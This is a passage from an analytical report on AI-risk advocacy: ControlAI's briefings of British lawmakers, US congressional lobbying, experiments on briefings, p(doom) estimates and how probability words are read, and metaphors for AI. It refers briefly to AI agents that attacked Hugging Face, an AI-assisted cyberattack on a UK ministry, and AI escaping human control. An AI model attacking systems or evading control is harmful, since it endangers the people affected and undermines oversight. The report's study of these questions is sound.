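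In October, however, ministers tabled a new clause in the same cyber security bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This is the closest the story comes to a binding decision in line with what ControlAI's signatories had asked for. The briefings may not have caused it, though, because the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face between the Commons debate and the new clause. *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* (Telecompaper) describes an amendment of 19 October meant to find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, which a government might want after such an attack with or without ControlAI.

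It is similarly unclear whether private briefings shaped Burnham's own words. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and that humans must always keep control of it (Self (2026), in *Burnham*). ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by February. But at the committee, Burnham cited evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the previous week (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

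### Persuading lawmakers or finding sympathisers

Many of the signatures clearly depended on ControlAI, because without its campaign there would have been no statement to sign. It is harder to tell whether its briefings changed minds or found people who would have agreed with anyone who asked. Either would help the campaign, since a private opinion has little influence until others know of it. If the message changed minds, ControlAI could expect similar results from parliamentarians it has not yet met, but if the briefings found sympathisers, it will eventually run out of them.

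The lawmakers who attended had chosen to spend 45 minutes hearing about the dangers of AI. ControlAI says that it wrote to all lawmakers (Andrea, 2026), yet the number of briefings García Martínez had given by February 2026 equaled only about 8% of the number of British lawmakers. A rate of one in two among these volunteers is weak evidence about the other 92%.

The signatories also influenced one another. García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to win. Support then grew steadily until it reached 40 or 50, after which each new supporter took less effort to recruit because MPs saw colleagues they trusted taking part. Some MPs may therefore have signed because their colleagues had, without being persuaded by the case against superintelligence. García Martínez also acknowledges that outside causes contributed to the growth, particularly the spread of sexualised deepfakes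 and the visible pace of AI development.

ControlAI could have tested the effect of its briefings with little extra work. It was giving about eight a month, so most parliamentarians had to wait anyway. It could have emailed the statement to all 1,700 parliamentarians and offered early briefings to a random half. Suppose that 8% of that half accepted and half of those signed, while 3% of everyone else, in both halves, signed without a briefing. About 7% of the invited half would sign, compared with 3% of the other half, a gap more than three times its standard error. Introductions between colleagues would narrow the gap, so the test would understate the effect of briefings.

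The two assessors compared ControlAI with eight other campaigns and judged it among the fastest they had found in recent British political history. They disclosed a conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group founded by some of ControlAI's staff that collaborates with ControlAI, and ControlAI could comment on their draft. The assessors published enough figures for others to check their conclusion.

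The result depends heavily on which legislators are counted. ControlAI's total combines MPs, peers and members of devolved legislatures, but MPs alone are easier to compare across campaigns. The 93 Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs.

| Campaign | What MPs were asked to do | MPs | Period | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Sign a statement on AI regulation | about 46 | 16 months | 35 |
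| Zero Hour | Support a climate and nature bill | 192 | about 5.5 years | 35 |
| People's Pledge | Support a referendum on EU membership | 87 | about 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask | Sign a parliamentary motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

By this measure ControlAI was as fast as Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. Its rate would be lower still if measured from September 2024, when García Martínez says the first briefings took place, instead of from December, the date the assessors use. But it had only about three people working on Parliament, while Friends of the Earth, which ran the Big Ask, had between 10 and 20. Its subject was also the least familiar. According to lgonza and the co-author, when ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US representative Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on AI extinction risk, whereas voters had been arguing about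 climate change and Europe for years.

Signing also demands little, and support fell as the requests became more demanding. At most about a quarter of the MPs who signed ControlAI's statement co-sponsored the shutdown clause. The Big Ask asked for even less than ControlAI, because a motion of that kind has no legal effect, but Parliament passed the Climate Change Act within four years of the campaign's launch.

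Most of ControlAI's signatories had no direct say in the government's decisions. The assessors counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI. Ministers control most of the Commons' time for legislation, so a campaign can persuade ordinary members without changing the law.

### Hundreds of meetings in Washington

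Similar work in the United States has produced fewer measurable results. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation in Washington, held 406 meetings with congressional staff in about two years. It spoke openly about catastrophic risk and promoted a model law under which the government would license the most powerful AI systems. It also held eight briefings for a total of more than 150 staff, and invited AI safety teams to show them dangerous AI behaviour.

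Three congressional offices accepted the centre's changes to their draft bills. One change gave a safety office more powers. Three offices named the centre when they announced bills it had endorsed, and a congressman it had supported sent AI companies a letter with phrases similar to those in its questionnaire for candidates. Congress did not pass the centre's proposed licensing law. In 2025 the centre ran out of money and closed. A former employee later blamed hasty hiring and funders' reluctance to pay for advocacy, and admitted that nobody really knew what the work had achieved.

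The centre's rate of one accepted set of edits per 135 meetings is far lower than ControlAI's one signature for every two briefings. But changing the text of a bill is much closer to a binding decision than signing a statement, and the centre mostly met staff, who cannot sign public statements on a member's behalf. Its executive director estimated that a typical congressional staff member has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If so, a single meeting uses all of that time, and the next advocate may have to start again.

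Another advocate met congressional staff 50 to 70 times in May and June 2023, around the time of the extinction statement. Staff were curious and had few fixed opinions, and many asked whether the advocate had a draft bill. The advocate mentioned loss of control only as one item on a longer list of dangers. In the advocate's judgement, the main result was that staff thought more about AI and gave it higher priority in their offices, which is at most a change in attention and concern. Someone who had tried similar work in 2018 warned that staff have a hundred other priorities and are good at pretending to listen. García Martínez similarly worries that British parliamentarians are too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, so ControlAI counts signatures and introductions instead of compliments.

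### A randomised briefing

The closest evidence on the effects of briefings comes from Zelizer's experiments in a Southern state legislature, which he described to the Niskanen Center. In 2015 he worked in the legislature as an unpaid intern for a caucus of legislators interested in veterans' affairs, and met about 75 of them. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each legislator four, chosen at random. Each legislator received about a page of research and about 15 minutes of discussion covering all four. Zelizer then checked which bills each legislator had publicly co-sponsored.

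Because the four bills each legislator hears about are chosen at random, the other 12 show what legislators would have done without a briefing. The comparison is fair even though legislators who agree to a meeting may be unusually interested in veterans. The design also suits a small legislature, since 75 people supply about 300 briefed combinations of legislator and bill and 900 unbriefed ones.

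For every 20 legislators Zelizer briefed, one more co-sponsored a bill. He repeated the experiment in 2016 and looked for effects on colleagues. Legislators shared offices in pairs, and their assistants sat together and talked all day. Combining the two years, Zelizer estimated that a briefing affected the recipient's officemate about 60% as much as the recipient, or one extra co-sponsor for every 33 officemates. This supports García Martínez's impression that interest spreads from one parliamentarian to the next.

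Christian Fong, interviewed on the same podcast, found a similar effect in actual votes in the US Congress. When a member joined a committee in the middle of a session, colleagues who regularly co-sponsored that member's bills voted with the member about four more times that session on the committee's subjects. They already agreed in 73% of votes, which left limited room for an increase. Fong interprets this to mean that legislators who cannot judge a technical bill copy a colleague who can. A campaign on AI might therefore gain more by thoroughly informing one respected committee member than by giving 20 others a quick introduction.

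Zelizer's one in 20 is far below ControlAI's one in two, but Zelizer counted only the supporters whom a briefing added, whereas ControlAI counted everyone who signed after one, including those who would have signed anyway. At Zelizer's rate, ControlAI's 160 briefings would have added eight of the 78 signatures. They could easily have added more than eight, because very few parliamentarians would have heard of the statement otherwise, and because two advisers spent 45 minutes on one subject and then asked for a signature.

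There are also reasons to expect a briefing on AI to have less effect. Veterans' bills are popular with both parties, and Zelizer thinks colleagues would influence one another much less on contested or prominent issues, where legislators have more information. He worked for a caucus that legislators had formed with the Speaker's approval, an arrangement that an outside campaigner could not easily get. He told legislators what a bill would do, while an adviser on AI risk must first convince them there is a problem.

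The extra support did not guarantee that a bill would become law. One of the bills would have helped students in military training who were losing part of a state scholarship because they had to take extra classes. It appealed to supporters of both the military and education, but it would have cost perhaps half a million dollars and did not pass.

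## Numerical probabilities and forecasts

The statement that ControlAI shows parliamentarians gives no probability of extinction, though a number would seem to make the warning more definite. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". People in the industry call such a figure p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Harford (2026) observes in *The problem with P(doom)* that the term is now mainstream.

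### What a probability of catastrophe means

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. An insurer can estimate a house's flood risk from records of past floods. Amodei has no comparable record to draw on, so his figure expresses a degree of belief.

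Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such figures sound scientific although no data support them. Geoffrey Hinton gives 10–20% himself but says that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). This is a good reason to distrust the precision of the figures, but a legislator who opposes a safety bill because catastrophe is "far-fetched" is also relying on a probability that nobody has measured.

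The figures are also nearly impossible to check. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tests forecasters by having them predict something measurable by a set date, then waiting to see whether they were right. Harford points out that this is not a satisfactory way to test a forecast of human extinction. Even a safe outcome would be only weak evidence about which forecaster was more accurate. Suppose a senator trusts two experts equally, and one puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 10% while the other puts it at 25%. If ten years pass safely, the senator's confidence in the first expert should rise only from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.75), or about 55%.

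Published estimates also refer to different events and deadlines. The largest recent set comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In September, the institute added forecasts by four leading AI models in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Who | Estimate | Event | Deadline |
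|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | None given |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None given |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | 0.3%, 2% and 5% | AI causes the death of more than 10% of people | 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
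| Four AI models (median) | 0.47%, 6% and 12.3% | AI causes the death of at least 10% of people | 2030, 2050 and 2100 |

The details of forecasts often change when people repeat them. Even the Forecasting Research Institute describes Amodei's upper figure as a 25% chance of "human extinction", which is narrower than what he said. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "next decade" correctly but then changes it to "by 2030". If the predicted event hasn't happened by 2030, readers who remember that version could count the forecast as a false alarm, although Hubinger's deadline would still be six years away.

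### Why experts' figures differ

Some individual estimates fall far outside the table's range. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun considers it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Different definitions explain part of the gap. Scribner notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how AI will develop, how hard it will be to align with human aims and how institutions will respond.

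The Forecasting Research Institute measured how much one of these assumptions matters by asking its panel to consider two versions of 2030. In the slow version, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 1% in the slow version and 5% in the rapid one. For a catastrophe by 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%. Two experts who agree about the danger of powerful AI can therefore publish very different probabilities if they disagree about when it will arrive.

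*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the heads of AI companies overestimated it slightly. This is a reason to give more weight to forecasts of rapid progress, but it does not show that the company heads are also right about catastrophe.

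Experts may also disagree about the risk because some know less about AI safety than others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled machine-learning experts had little exposure to the field's core concepts. This lack of exposure may be a result of scepticism as well as a cause, because people who are already worried are more likely to study the subject.

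A single survey can be reported with different headline figures. In the 2023 survey, the mean was three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. For example, if nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%.

The choice of estimate could decide whether a government acts. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that many risk-governance frameworks call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable", a level that would normally trigger mandatory mitigation. In a chart that Scribner reproduces from researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%, about twice that limit. The 0.3% from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is about a thirtieth of it. Hubinger's 10% over a decade, spread evenly,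 is about 5% over five years, so even an estimate that made headlines around the world might fall below the limit.

### How people read words for probability

An expert can avoid the dispute over numbers by using words. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher whose estimate *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists as 46%, said in September that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One legislator could take "meaningful" to mean 2% and another 40%.

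Friedman, Baker and colleagues describe such a misunderstanding between the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and President John F. Kennedy. The Joint Chiefs privately agreed that a military plan had about a 30% chance of success, but told Kennedy in a report that it had "a fair chance". The report's author thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable.

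The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, tries to prevent this by defining its terms. "Very likely", for example, means a probability above 90%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, tested how laypeople in 24 countries and 17 languages understood these terms. The vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham Now. Adding the numerical range beside the words increased the share of readings that fitted the IPCC's definitions, and doubled it for the most extreme terms.

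Yet Verma, Howgego and Padma report that only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the definitions, even when they saw the numbers. David Budescu suggested to them that some readers could not set aside their own opinion of the event. Likewise, a senator who thinks AI takeover is science fiction may hear "10%" and assume the real probability is lower.

Readers also interpret probabilities according to what they consider normal. According to *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, people take "a slight chance" of rain to mean a higher probability in London than in Madrid. Something similar happens with numbers. When psychologists told people that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching mild malaria, the words people used to describe that chance depended on whether the destination was Calcutta or Honolulu.

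Readers in the IPCC studies interpreted extreme terms as closer to the middle of the scale than intended. If readers do the same with AI, a catastrophe described as "very unlikely" may sound more probable than the writer meant, and one described as "almost certain" may sound less probable. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to print words and ranges together, and to let its experts narrow a range where the data allowed, for instance from "likely (60%–85%)" to "likely (65%–75%)". Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, drew up word lists from evidence about how people understand the terms. Readers understood these lists better than those used by the IPCC and by American and British intelligence agencies.

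### Numbers given to national security officials

Intelligence agencies have often preferred words to numbers because they fear that a number makes a guess look more rigorous than it is, and so encourages leaders to act on it. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this concern in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) with 407 people attending two advanced military education programmes. Most were US lieutenant colonels, colonels or naval officers of equivalent rank, and a quarter were civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies. More than 95% of those invited took part, so the sample avoids much of the self-selection that weakens surveys of legislators. The researchers also recruited 3,017 members of the public online.

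The main group of 208 officials, at the National War College, read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces against insurgents. Half saw every probability in words, such as "likely", and half as percentages, such as 65%. The researchers also varied whether the odds were good, middling or poor. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate their support for the action and for waiting for more information. A second group of 199 officials, at Air University, read only the hostage story with middling odds.

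| Group | Material | Change in support when words became numbers |
|---|---|---|
| National War College | All scenarios | −0.10 (not significant) |
| National War College | Hostage rescue, middling odds | −0.92 |
| Air University | Hostage rescue, middling odds | −0.81 |
| Members of the public | All scenarios | −0.45 |

Numerical probabilities did not make any group more eager to act. They made the public clearly more cautious, but among officials the only clear effect was in one version of one scenario. The War College result for that version could be due to chance, since the researchers made nine such comparisons, but it is more credible because the Air University group showed the same effect. Air University officials who saw numbers were also more willing to wait for information. Their average support for delay was 4.11, compared with 3.14 among those who did not see numbers. Friedman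 and colleagues consider the responses of officials and the public broadly similar. Across all the scenarios, though, the War College officials reacted less than the public did, and as with many of Kertzer's pairs, the elite sample is too small to tell by how much.

The researchers do not settle why numbers had this effect. One possibility is that numbers let readers calculate the overall chance of success. In the hostage story, it was "likely" that the hostages were at the compound and, if so, "very likely" that soldiers could bring them out alive. Both phrases sound encouraging, but a reader given 65% and 80% can multiply them and find that the rescue has only a 52% chance of success.

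All three stories asked officials to approve a dangerous action, whereas a law on AI is supposed to reduce a danger. If numbers make officials want to wait, a minister may delay the release of a powerful model, but a legislator may also delay a safety bill.

The War College officials and some of the public also took a second test, in which they estimated probabilities for questions such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Friedman and colleagues scored each estimate by the squared gap between it and the outcome, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives 90% to a claim that turns out to be false scores 0.81, and someone who gives it 70% scores 0.49. Officials who answered in percentages scored 14% worse than those who chose from seven phrases, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. The weakest estimators accounted for most of the difference, and officials who scored better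 than the median did about as well with numbers as with words.

An AI expert pressed for a percentage may therefore express more certainty than they would in words, especially without practice at estimating. Brief training may help. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a later study of 1,894 national security officials, Friedman (2025) found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments of uncertainty.

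### When a range of estimates changes the decision

A company's board would use a probability to compare the cost of safeguards with the expected loss from a failure. Suppose a bank's management proposes to spend $50 million on safeguards against a failure of its AI systems that would cost $10 billion. If the failure has a 1% probability, the expected loss is 0.01 × $10 billion, or $100 million. If the safeguards would certainly prevent the failure, they are worth twice their price.

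| Estimated probability of failure | Expected loss | Compared with the $50 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 million | Safeguards cost too much |
| 0.5% | $50 million | Break-even |
| 1% | $100 million | Safeguards are worthwhile |
| 10% | $1 billion | Safeguards are worthwhile |

If expert estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, a director can justify either decision by choosing which expert to cite. If safeguards only halved the probability of failure, the break-even point would rise to 1%, equal to management's original estimate.

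A director may reasonably ask for more study before choosing. Suppose the three estimates of 0.1%, 1% and 10% seem equally plausible. Their average, 3.7%, gives an expected loss of $370 million, so the board should buy the safeguards if it has to decide today. But there is a one-in-three chance that a perfect study would put the true figure at 0.1%. The board would then save $50 million by skipping the safeguards and accept an expected loss of $10 million, for a net gain of $40 million. The study is therefore worth up to a third of that, or about $13 million.

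If the estimates refer to the coming year and the failure is equally likely in any month, each month spent waiting for the study without safeguards also adds about $30 million of expected loss, more than twice what the study is worth. The board should therefore buy the safeguards at once unless the study would take less than about two weeks. A director who hears only that "experts disagree" will probably not make this calculation, and is likely to ask for the study because it looks prudent. People also tend to prefer known odds to ambiguous ones, and asking for more study lets them put off a decision with ambiguous odds. An advocate who gives a board a wide range of estimates should therefore also estimate the cost of each month's delay.

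### Forecasts of nearer events

No experiment seems to have randomly assigned legislators or directors to receive a numerical probability of AI catastrophe, or a dated forecast of AI progress, and then measured their response. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) comes closest, but it surveyed people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard. Before the event, their average estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, three times the average among AI researchers. Members of a legislative committee are unlikely to start with an estimate that high.

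Even an accurate figure may not help officials decide. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe maker who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not ask whether people would get it from mainframes or laptops. An estimate of a 10% chance of doom has the same weakness. A legislator cannot learn from it whether to worry more about terrorists using AI to make a weapon or about AI escaping human control, and these dangers call for different laws.

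Forecasts of smaller events are easier to check and fall within a politician's career. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the general public 35%, so the experts' estimate would probably surprise many voters, and they could accept it without believing that AI might cause extinction.

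The same experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This may be the survey's most useful number for a director of a company that builds its products on such systems. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released both models, but a foreign customer would still have lost access.

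## Definitions, analogies and metaphors for AI

A legislator who accepts that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe still has to decide what kind of problem it is. Advocates and lobbyists often answer with a comparison, which lets them propose a policy without having to argue for it. If AI is like a nuclear weapon, governments need a treaty. If it is like a medicine, a regulator should approve it before sale. If AI development is a race between countries, each country should develop it faster.

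### Policies that come with a comparison

*AI is Like…*, a review by the legal research organisation LawAI, collects 55 analogies for AI and the concerns each one brings to policymakers' attention. The table gives some common comparisons, the policy each tends to suggest and a way AI differs from the thing compared.

| AI as | Suggested policy | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | A treaty with inspections | Inspectors can track uranium, but people can copy a model's files in hours |
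| Medicine | Approval before sale | A medicine has a stated use, while a general AI model has thousands |
| Ordinary product | Product safety rules | Some dangers arise during development, before there is anything to sell |
| Tool | Penalties for people who misuse it | AI agents can take steps that no user asked for |
| Race between countries | Fewer rules and more spending | Every country could lose if a system escaped control |

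The same comparison can support opposite policies. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated nuclear treaties, but they also built tens of thousands of warheads, so a senator who hears that AI is like the bomb may want the United States to build it first. Comparisons to international institutions also imply different policies depending on the institution. An AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect national projects, whereas an AI version of CERN, the European physics laboratory, would have countries build the technology together.

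LawAI describes cases in which a comparison seems to have influenced institutions. The US military spoke of the internet as "cyberspace", another domain of war alongside land, sea, air and space. This expanded its role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. The choice of comparison could also affect how courts treat chatbots. US law protects online services from liability for what their users post. A judge who sees a chatbot as a kind of search engine might extend that protection to it, but one who sees it as the author of its answers would not.

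Cases such as the description of cyberspace as a new domain of war involve binding decisions, which experiments on wording almost never study. But these cases can't show that the description came before the desire for the policy. Officers who already wanted a larger role in cybersecurity had a good reason to describe cyberspace that way.

### The argument from bridges, medicines and aircraft

ControlAI uses an explicit version of the comparison with other industries when it briefs British parliamentarians. García Martínez sets it out in three steps:

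1. AI is comparable to other high-risk sectors.
2. High-risk sectors are subject to strict safety standards.
3. Therefore, AI should also be subject to strict safety standards.

Bridges, medicines and aircraft serve as examples. Engineers must show that a bridge can bear several times its maximum expected load, and regulators and independent experts review the design. A drug company must test a medicine in several phases before selling it. Aircraft makers stress-test every component, and an aviation authority certifies the plane before it carries passengers.

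García Martínez notes that an opponent can either deny that AI resembles these industries or argue that their standards are excessive. The second objection reveals a missing premise. Step 2 is only the claim that the standards exist, which nobody disputes, while the conclusion is about what ought to happen. The advocate must also claim that the standards are justified and that the reason for them applies to AI. That reason is most likely that a failure can kill people who never agreed to take the risk.

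A legislator who uses chatbots for recipes will not accept that reason. To them, the comparison assumes the danger it is supposed to establish, so the argument should work better after the advocate has given some evidence that AI is dangerous.

Legislators who accept the danger may still doubt that AI can be held to the same kind of standard as bridges. Engineers know how to calculate the load on a bridge, but AI developers have no agreed way to prove that a powerful system is safe, so a law that demanded proof would amount to a ban. ControlAI might welcome that, since it wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, but a legislator who thought they were supporting something like a building code might feel misled.

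The timing of approval also matters. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so a rule that applied only at the point of sale would have come too late. An advocate could reply that medicine regulators also control human trials, long before a drug is sold. This is a good answer, but it moves the meeting's discussion from AI to clinical trials.

García Martínez reports from experience that parliamentarians usually understand the argument and that an example can help, but the conversation may drift into the example's own field. Ten minutes on drug approval is a large part of a 45-minute briefing. The listener's opinion of the other industry also matters, since someone who thinks regulators approve medicines too slowly may hold that against the AI proposal.

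### Crime as a beast or a virus

Most comparisons in politics are a word or a phrase rather than a three-step argument. The best-known evidence that a single word can change the policy people prefer comes from *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011). Participants read a short report about rising crime in a fictional city. Half read that crime was a beast and half that it was a virus, with identical statistics.

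The researchers expected people to approach crime as they would a real beast or virus. They had first asked 28 other people about the literal cases. These people wanted to hunt down and cage a wild animal, but to find the source of a virus and prevent its spread. For crime, the equivalent of the first response is enforcement, such as more police and longer sentences, and the equivalent of the second is social reform, such as better schools.

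The table shows how many people in each group favoured enforcement. Its last row comes from a follow-up by Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*

| Experiment | Answers analysed | What people did | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, several metaphorical phrases | 455 | Proposed a solution | 74% | 56% |
| 2011, one word changed | 246 | Proposed a solution | 71% | 54% |
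| 2011, one word changed | 178 | Chose an issue to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| 2011, metaphor in the last sentence | 172 | Chose an issue to investigate | 31% | 36% |
| 2014, one word changed | 1,026, including a neutral group | Ranked five policies (first choice) | 53% | 55% |

In the early experiments, describing crime as a beast raised support for enforcement by 17 or 18 percentage points. Hardly any participants thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most said they had relied on the crime statistics. The effect disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the crime report they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by organising the information that follows it. If so, advocates who compare AI with a medicine should do so before explaining how AI works.

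In a 2013 study, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky had people choose from a list of policies and again found that the metaphor affected their choices. Steen and colleagues followed up with four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, and did not find the effect. They added a neutral version, "crime is a problem", which the earlier studies lacked. They also tested a version without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which might have continued the metaphor through the rest of the report.

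Their first three experiments, with about 250 people each, could easily have missed a small effect, so they ran the fourth with 1,026. In that one, the beast group chose enforcement slightly less often than the virus group, and the neutral group, at 56%, was about the same as both. The data are consistent with the beast metaphor doing anything from lowering support for enforcement by about 10 points to raising it by about 5, which excludes gaps as large as those found in 2011.

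In the two experiments that also asked people for their preferences beforehand, reading the crime report made them favour enforcement more, whichever word it used.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that public opinion about crime had shifted since their first studies, and that they still found an effect with updated materials. Even if they are right, an effect that depends on the year, the list of options and the position of one sentence is a poor basis for choosing a slogan. Metaphors may matter more for AI, because fewer people have settled opinions about it than about crime, but the crime studies can't establish that.

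### Defining AI as a computer process

The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to talk about social issues, has tested definitions and metaphors for AI itself. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) aims to help campaigners who are concerned about bias and want people to see AI as something humans make and control. The institute ran the surveys behind it between July 2022 and March 2023, when many Americans had never used a chatbot.

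A pilot survey of 250 people tested five definitions of AI. Each person rated nine statements, such as "AI can develop a consciousness", then read one of the definitions and rated the statements again. According to the FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement, two definitions did best. One described AI as "a computer process that is used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data". The other also described AI as finding patterns, but added that it lacks the awareness or consciousness that humans have. Both made people more likely to understand that AI detects patterns and less likely to think of it as sentient.

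This is weak evidence of a change of mind. Only about 50 people read each definition. No group read an unrelated text, so we can't tell how much the answers would have changed just from seeing the questions twice. People who had read that AI has no consciousness may also have simply repeated the text when asked whether AI can develop consciousness. Only 21% of participants said that their understanding of AI had changed.

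FrameWorks then tested longer messages on 7,867 US adults in three waves. In each wave, a control group read nothing, and the others read a message for at least 30 seconds before answering questions. The researchers converted the answers into scores out of 100. The table shows how scores differed from the control group's for some of the messages that FrameWorks later recommended.

| Message | Belief measured | Change |
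|---|---|---|
| AI "echoes" society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75 (not significant) |
| AI "echoes" the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.50 |
| AI "amplifies" bias | AI is unbiased | −3.99 |
| AI "amplifies" bias | Biased AI causes harm | +3.57 (marginal) |
| People are involved at every stage (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.42 and −6.23 (one marginal) |

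The results suggest that the "echo" metaphor contributed little. Both messages used it, but only the one about powerful people had a detectable effect. Testing the metaphor alone would have required a version of the same paragraph with a plain word such as "repeats" in place of "echoes".

Only about 225 people read each message. If their scores typically varied by about 20 points, a difference would have to reach nearly 4 points to be statistically significant, and several differences in the table are close to that size. The third wave compared 14 messages with the control group on at least five sets of questions, which makes at least 70 comparisons. Three or four of those would pass the usual 5% test by chance. Some of the published effects are therefore probably due to chance or overestimated.

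FrameWorks also asked about support for policies, including compulsory audits of training data and a new federal regulator, but the effects it published to support its recommendations were all on beliefs about AI. On the outcome ladder, a belief that AI can be biased is close to concern and well below a vote.

Still, the definitions matter to anyone who warns about extinction. In focus groups and interviews, some participants who began by arguing that AI could one day take over human societies seemed reassured when they read that it has no consciousness. FrameWorks counts this as a success, because it wanted to move the conversation away from "unrealized dystopian concerns" and towards harms it considers more pressing.

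The reassurance is mistaken, because a system does not have to be conscious to escape human control. García Martínez advises people who brief lawmakers to be ready to correct the belief that only a conscious or evil system could scheme. An advocate could therefore use the FrameWorks definition and add that a computer process can still pursue a goal its developers did not intend. Another drawback, according to FrameWorks, is that people who think of AI as mere data processing may conclude that it is objective and free of error.

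FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), an August toolkit, extends the definition to say that AI uses patterns to make predictions or support decisions. It also advises against metaphors that imply AI "thinks", "decides" or "knows". This advice was already hard to follow when the toolkit was published, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did much more than support someone else's decisions.

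In *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* (2026), Nat Kendall-Taylor, the chief executive of FrameWorks, defends the advice. Kendall-Taylor argues that speaking of those agents as if they were characters from *Terminator 2* led policymakers towards solutions such as punishing the agents, when they should have been regulating the companies. Kendall-Taylor also criticises senators who say AI is moving too fast for Congress, because a legislator who thinks a technology is unstoppable has little reason to regulate it.

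The point about inevitability is plausible, but Kendall-Taylor cites no experiment on the words used after the attack. Two members of the House asked OpenAI in writing for a briefing, so the talk of rogue agents did not stop them from holding the company to account.

### Competition with China as an arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested messages about an AI arms race in a survey of 2,000 Americans that they published in 2019. It is now a historical document, since it predates ChatGPT. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains that everyone first read that leading analysts believed a US–China arms race in AI was beginning. A control group read nothing more. Each of the others read one of three short news articles:

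- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, according to a national security official.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

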